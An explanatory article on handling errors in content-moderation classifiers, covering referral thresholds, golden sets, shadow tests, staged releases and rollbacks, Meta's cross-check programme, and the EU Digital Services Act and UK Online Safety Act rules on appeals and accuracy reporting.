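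The classifier correctly flagged the account. The decision that mattered came later, when people applied a second threshold to it. If an operator had counted this case as a missed harm and lowered the classifier's threshold, its reviewers would have received more accounts but handled the most worrying ones the same way.

OpenAI changed the referral criteria instead. In a letter to the Canadian government, it said that reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

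Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police involves the same tradeoff as lowering a classifier's threshold. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 accounts flagged for violent content, and five of the users are planning an attack. Under a strict standard, the reviewers might refer 50 accounts, including two of the five. Under a looser one, they might refer 1,000, including four. The police would have a chance to stop two more attacks, but the number of people wrongly reported would rise from 48 to 996. A visit from the police can do far more harm than a refused request, and people who don't know that a company reported them can't appeal. The operator would therefore have to audit a sample of referrals itself to estimate how often they were wrong, and check a sample of the other flagged accounts for people it should have reported.

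## Checks before release, and legal duties to hear complaints

An operator that thinks it knows how to fix a classifier still has to test the fix before relying on it. Much of the published advice on testing comes from TSPA's curriculum and from Bursztein's accounts of work at Google. Both draw on long experience with large systems, but neither compares operators that follow the advice with operators that don't. The main argument for each step is that it catches a fault the other steps would miss. Combined with the audits described earlier, the advice leads to this sequence:

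1. Sort the complaints by cause.
2. Confirm the fault with a random audit.
3. Make the smallest change that fixes it.
4. Run the new version on the golden set.
5. Shadow-test it against the current version.
6. Release it to a small share of traffic.
7. Watch both kinds of error.
8. Roll back if the figures cross a limit chosen in advance.

### From complaints to a proposed fix

Suppose 60 students win appeals over blocked chemistry questions. The operator finds that the classifier misjudged 35, while 15 reversals came from a recent policy change and 10 from a bug. Only the 35 misjudgments are a reason to change the classifier. TSPA warns that a problem can have several causes at once, so complaints may continue after the operator fixes one. Sorting appeals by cause also won't help the operator find faults that nobody complained about.

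A random audit of blocked chemistry questions shows whether the 35 mistakes belong to a common pattern. If 150 of 200 sampled questions were harmless, the classifier needs changing. If only four were, correcting individual cases may be enough. The audit will miss the fault if the reviewers misread the policy in the same way as the people who labelled the training data.

The smallest change is the one that alters the fewest other decisions, such as an exception for one textbook phrase. Small changes are easier to test and undo, but dozens of exceptions can hide the need to rewrite the policy.

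Even a threshold change can wrongly block many more requests if the operator pushes it too far. Bursztein (2018) gives an invented example in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*. Cutting the false negative rate from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the false positive rate from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it again to 0.1% raises the false positive rate to 2%. With 1,000 harmful requests in a million, the first cut would prevent one miss and add about 1,200 wrong blocks. The second would prevent one more miss and add about 15,800.

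### What a golden set can miss

Bursztein recommends launching a new version only if it correctly classifies a "golden set" of curated attacks and normal content. This check catches new errors on content the classifier used to get right, including errors caused by false feedback. The operator should score each type of harm separately, as Sangfor does, because a good average can hide poor performance on one type.

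A golden set is usually too small to measure rare mistakes. If it contains 1,000 harmless cases, a classifier version with a false positive rate of 0.2% will wrongly block two of them on average, and a version with twice that rate will block four. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. But over a million harmless requests, the higher rate would mean about 2,000 more wrong blocks.

Golden sets also go out of date. Suppose every harmful case in the set is two years old, and 20% of today's harmful requests use a newer disguise. A version that catches 95% of the old kind and 10% of the new kind will score 95% on the set, but its recall on real traffic will be only 78%. The operator therefore has to keep adding recent confirmed cases. It should also keep the old ones, because attackers can return to an old method if a new version stops catching it.

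Leaking golden cases into the training data has a similar effect. Suppose a version would classify 90% of new cases correctly, but it has memorised 200 of the 1,000 golden cases from its training data. It will score about 92%, so it could pass a 91% requirement that it should have failed. Searching the training data for near-duplicates of the golden cases helps to find leaks, but engineers can also fit a version to the golden set by adjusting the version until it passes. Keeping some cases hidden from them until the final test limits this.

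### Reviewing only the disagreements

A shadow test can measure much smaller changes because it uses live traffic. The new version scores every request, while the current version still makes the decisions. The two versions' error counts can differ only because of requests on which their verdicts differ, so reviewers need to check only those requests.

Suppose the versions disagree on 3,000 requests in the million-request example. Reviewers check 300 randomly chosen requests from each group without knowing which version blocked them:

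| | Requests | Reviewed | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful | Estimated permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current version blocks | 1,800 | 300 | 15 | 90 | 1,710 |
| Only the new version blocks | 1,200 | 300 | 15 | 60 | 1,140 |

The new version would stop blocking 1,710 permitted requests and start blocking 1,140 others, so false positives would fall by about 570. It would let through 90 harmful requests that the current version catches and catch 60 that the current version misses, so misses would rise by about 30. On these estimates, the update is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 19 times as bad as a wrong block.

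At one minute each, the 600 reviews take ten hours. The estimated changes in false positives and misses each have a margin of error of about 50. False positives would almost certainly fall, but misses could fall by up to about 20 or rise by up to about 80. Reviewing all 3,000 disagreements would take 50 hours and leave only the reviewers' mistakes as a source of error. This is still far less work than looking for misses by random sampling.

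A shadow test can't reveal harmful requests that both versions miss, which would number about 40 here. It also can't show how people will react to the new version, because nobody has encountered it yet. When the live version blocks a request to an AI model, the conversation may end or change course, so the new version never scores what the user would have asked next. Bursztein also suggests backtesting, which means running the new version on past traffic. It has the same limits, and the traffic may be out of date.

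### Releasing in stages

Bursztein also suggests an A/B test, in which a random share of traffic gets the new version. This can expose faults that occur after the classifier's decision, such as a broken appeal link. TSPA notes that such faults can be hard to notice because the decision looks correct. The test also gives the first evidence of how users and attackers respond.

But a small release provides little evidence about misses. If the new version handles 1% of the million requests, it will receive about ten harmful ones and miss about one. Even if it missed twice as many as expected, that would be only one extra miss, which might go unreported. The first stage can reveal only large failures, so the operator should increase the share gradually. The operator should also keep each account on a single version, so that attackers can't resend a blocked request until it reaches the more lenient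 one.

### When to roll back

After release, the operator has to watch false positives and false negatives separately. Google prioritised reducing false positives in Gmail's spam filter because users mind losing an important email more than deleting some spam. In 2018, Bursztein put the filter's false positive rate at 0.05% and its false negative rate at 0.1%.

Precision is a poor trigger for a rollback, as an example from the identity-verification company Persona shows. A new fraud model catches 950 attacks and wrongly flags 50 honest users, for a precision of 95%. Most of the attackers then give up. If the model catches 40 attacks and still wrongly flags 50 honest users, its precision falls to 44%. An operator that rolled back when precision fell below 50% would remove the model because it had deterred attackers. Tracking wrong flags as a share of honest users would avoid this mistake.

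The limit also has to allow for sampling error. From the shadow test, the operator expects about 1,430 false positives per million requests. If it audited 400 blocks for every million requests and rolled back whenever the estimate exceeded 1,500, chance alone would cause a rollback after roughly one audit in ten. A limit of 2,000, the old version's figure, would almost never cause a false alarm, but the operator would respond more slowly to a real problem. Misses need a different trigger because audits find few of them. The operator could roll back after a fall in recall on red-team items or a single confirmed report of severe harm.

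Bursztein advises operators to develop and test an incident plan that includes controls for delaying or halting the system and a list of people to call. Operators also have to keep the old version ready to run. Going back to it doesn't restore the posts or accounts that the faulty version removed, so reviewers have to recheck those decisions.

### A second review for high-impact decisions

Some mistakes are so damaging that an operator may want to check a decision before carrying it out. TSPA contrasts banning a long-inactive user with banning a major company that depends on the platform every day. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes the extra review that certain posts and accounts get.

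Meta began the programme in 2013 with lists of users whose content it particularly wanted to avoid removing by mistake. By October 2021, the lists had about 660,000 entries. Meta had also begun ranking flagged content from other users by the sensitivity of the topic and account, the severity of the penalty, the chance of a false positive and the number of people likely to see it. The whole system handled several thousand reviews a day, while Meta flagged and acted on millions of items.

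The lists protected some people much better than others, and Meta chose the names partly for business reasons. Until September 2020, most employees could add someone. Eligible users included human rights defenders and also valuable advertisers, who were included partly "to protect revenue". In a December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board found that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to meet Meta's human rights commitments. It also found that the extra review took more than five days on average, during which harmful posts could stay up. Meta had not shown the board that it tracked whether these decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

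The delay matters most for popular posts. Wrongly removing a post that a million people would see does a lot of damage, but so does taking five days to remove one that breaks the rules. The board recommended removing or hiding suspected severe violations while the review continues.

Cross-check can also hide faults in a classifier. If reviewers stop the system from removing a celebrity's post, the celebrity has no reason to appeal, and the classifier may keep removing similar posts by ordinary users. An operator should therefore count each removal that reviewers prevent as a false positive and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

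### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU a right to complain, regardless of their importance to the platform. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 20 requires online platforms to accept free electronic complaints for at least six months after a decision. The right also covers people whose harm reports the platform rejected. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

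Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them solely by automated means. This limits a practice TSPA describes, in which platforms automatically decide low-impact appeals and reject appeals from people who have abused the system. However, Article 20 doesn't specify how closely a person must examine each case. A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict and approves it within seconds may add little protection against error.

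Article 17 requires platforms to explain restrictions to the affected users and, where relevant, say whether automation was involved. The explanation helps users write a useful appeal. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, so platforms don't have to tell spammers what triggered the filter.

Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports or complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn them first and consider the number and share of unfounded submissions, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the person's intention. Someone with 10 unfounded complaints out of 12 is a stronger candidate for suspension than someone with 10 out of 500. The rule helps against obvious abuse, but a carefully written false appeal may not be manifestly unfounded. An operator can exclude doubtful complaints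 from its training data without suspending anyone.

Under Article 15, companies must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argued that accuracy here should mean precision and recall. The instructions for the EU's common template, which Lexaris reproduces, call for precision, recall and plain accuracy for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, along with an explanation of the method. Companies must also disclose substantial changes in how they define or calculate their figures.

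These reports can help outsiders find a poor classifier, but Article 15 sets no minimum precision or recall. An annual average also can't show whether a particular update helped. None of these four articles requires a golden set, a shadow test or a rollback plan.

The Act generally exempts small companies from Article 15 reporting and from Articles 20 and 23, unless they run a very large platform. A small company has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

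### Which AI services the EU rules cover

How the Act applies to an AI product depends on what each part of the product does. Articles 20 and 23 cover online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an AI model doesn't fit that description well, so if a model's classifier blocks a student's chemistry question, the student probably has no right to complain under Article 20.

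In August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks from its service. Articles 20 and 23 of the Act still don't apply to ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million EU users. They consider the status of ordinary chat unsettled, though OpenAI might have to assess it as a system related to search.

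In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic likewise treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act, and says that the Commission's template doesn't always suit such a service. The moderation it reports includes blocking web addresses through its search provider. EU figures for AI companies may therefore leave out most of the blocks that their users encounter.

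### The UK's rules on appeals and accuracy

The UK's Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services to let people complain if they lose content or access because the service judged their content illegal. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes with measures that services can take to comply. For large or riskier services, the measures include targets for the speed and accuracy of appeal decisions.

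Ofcom's codes also say that after a successful appeal, a service should restore the content and, as far as it can, stop its automation from removing the same content again. If the service finds a pattern of mistakes, it should correct its moderation guidance where necessary. Article 20 of the EU law has no equivalent requirement to prevent repeat removals. A service could comply with Ofcom's provision on repeat removals by storing the restored item as an exception. But if the reviewer was wrong, the exception would keep harmful content available, so severe cases deserve a second review before the service adds one.

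In its codes, Ofcom recommends that services detect known child sexual abuse images by hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of illegal material. It also recommends that they have people review an appropriate share of the matches and balance precision against recall, but it lets each service decide the exact balance.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, goes further by recommending that certain services look for previously unidentified abuse images. It also recommends banning users who share such material. The online safety minister, Murray, laid the amended codes before Parliament the same day, along with a new code on proactive technologies (*Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026).

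Detecting new images is harder than matching known ones, and false positives could lead to wrongful bans. Suppose people upload 100 million images, 1,000 of which are new abuse images. A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other images. About 8% of the flagged images would be abuse images, so a service that banned people without human review would mostly ban innocent users. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

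Ofcom can also issue notices about the use of technology to detect terrorism and child abuse content, and the law provides for minimum standards of accuracy for these tools. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom's advice to the government on those standards, published in May 2026, favoured accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. An audit can check whether a developer tested its tool properly, but without an independent test on new material, the auditor could miss the same faults that the developer's test set missed.
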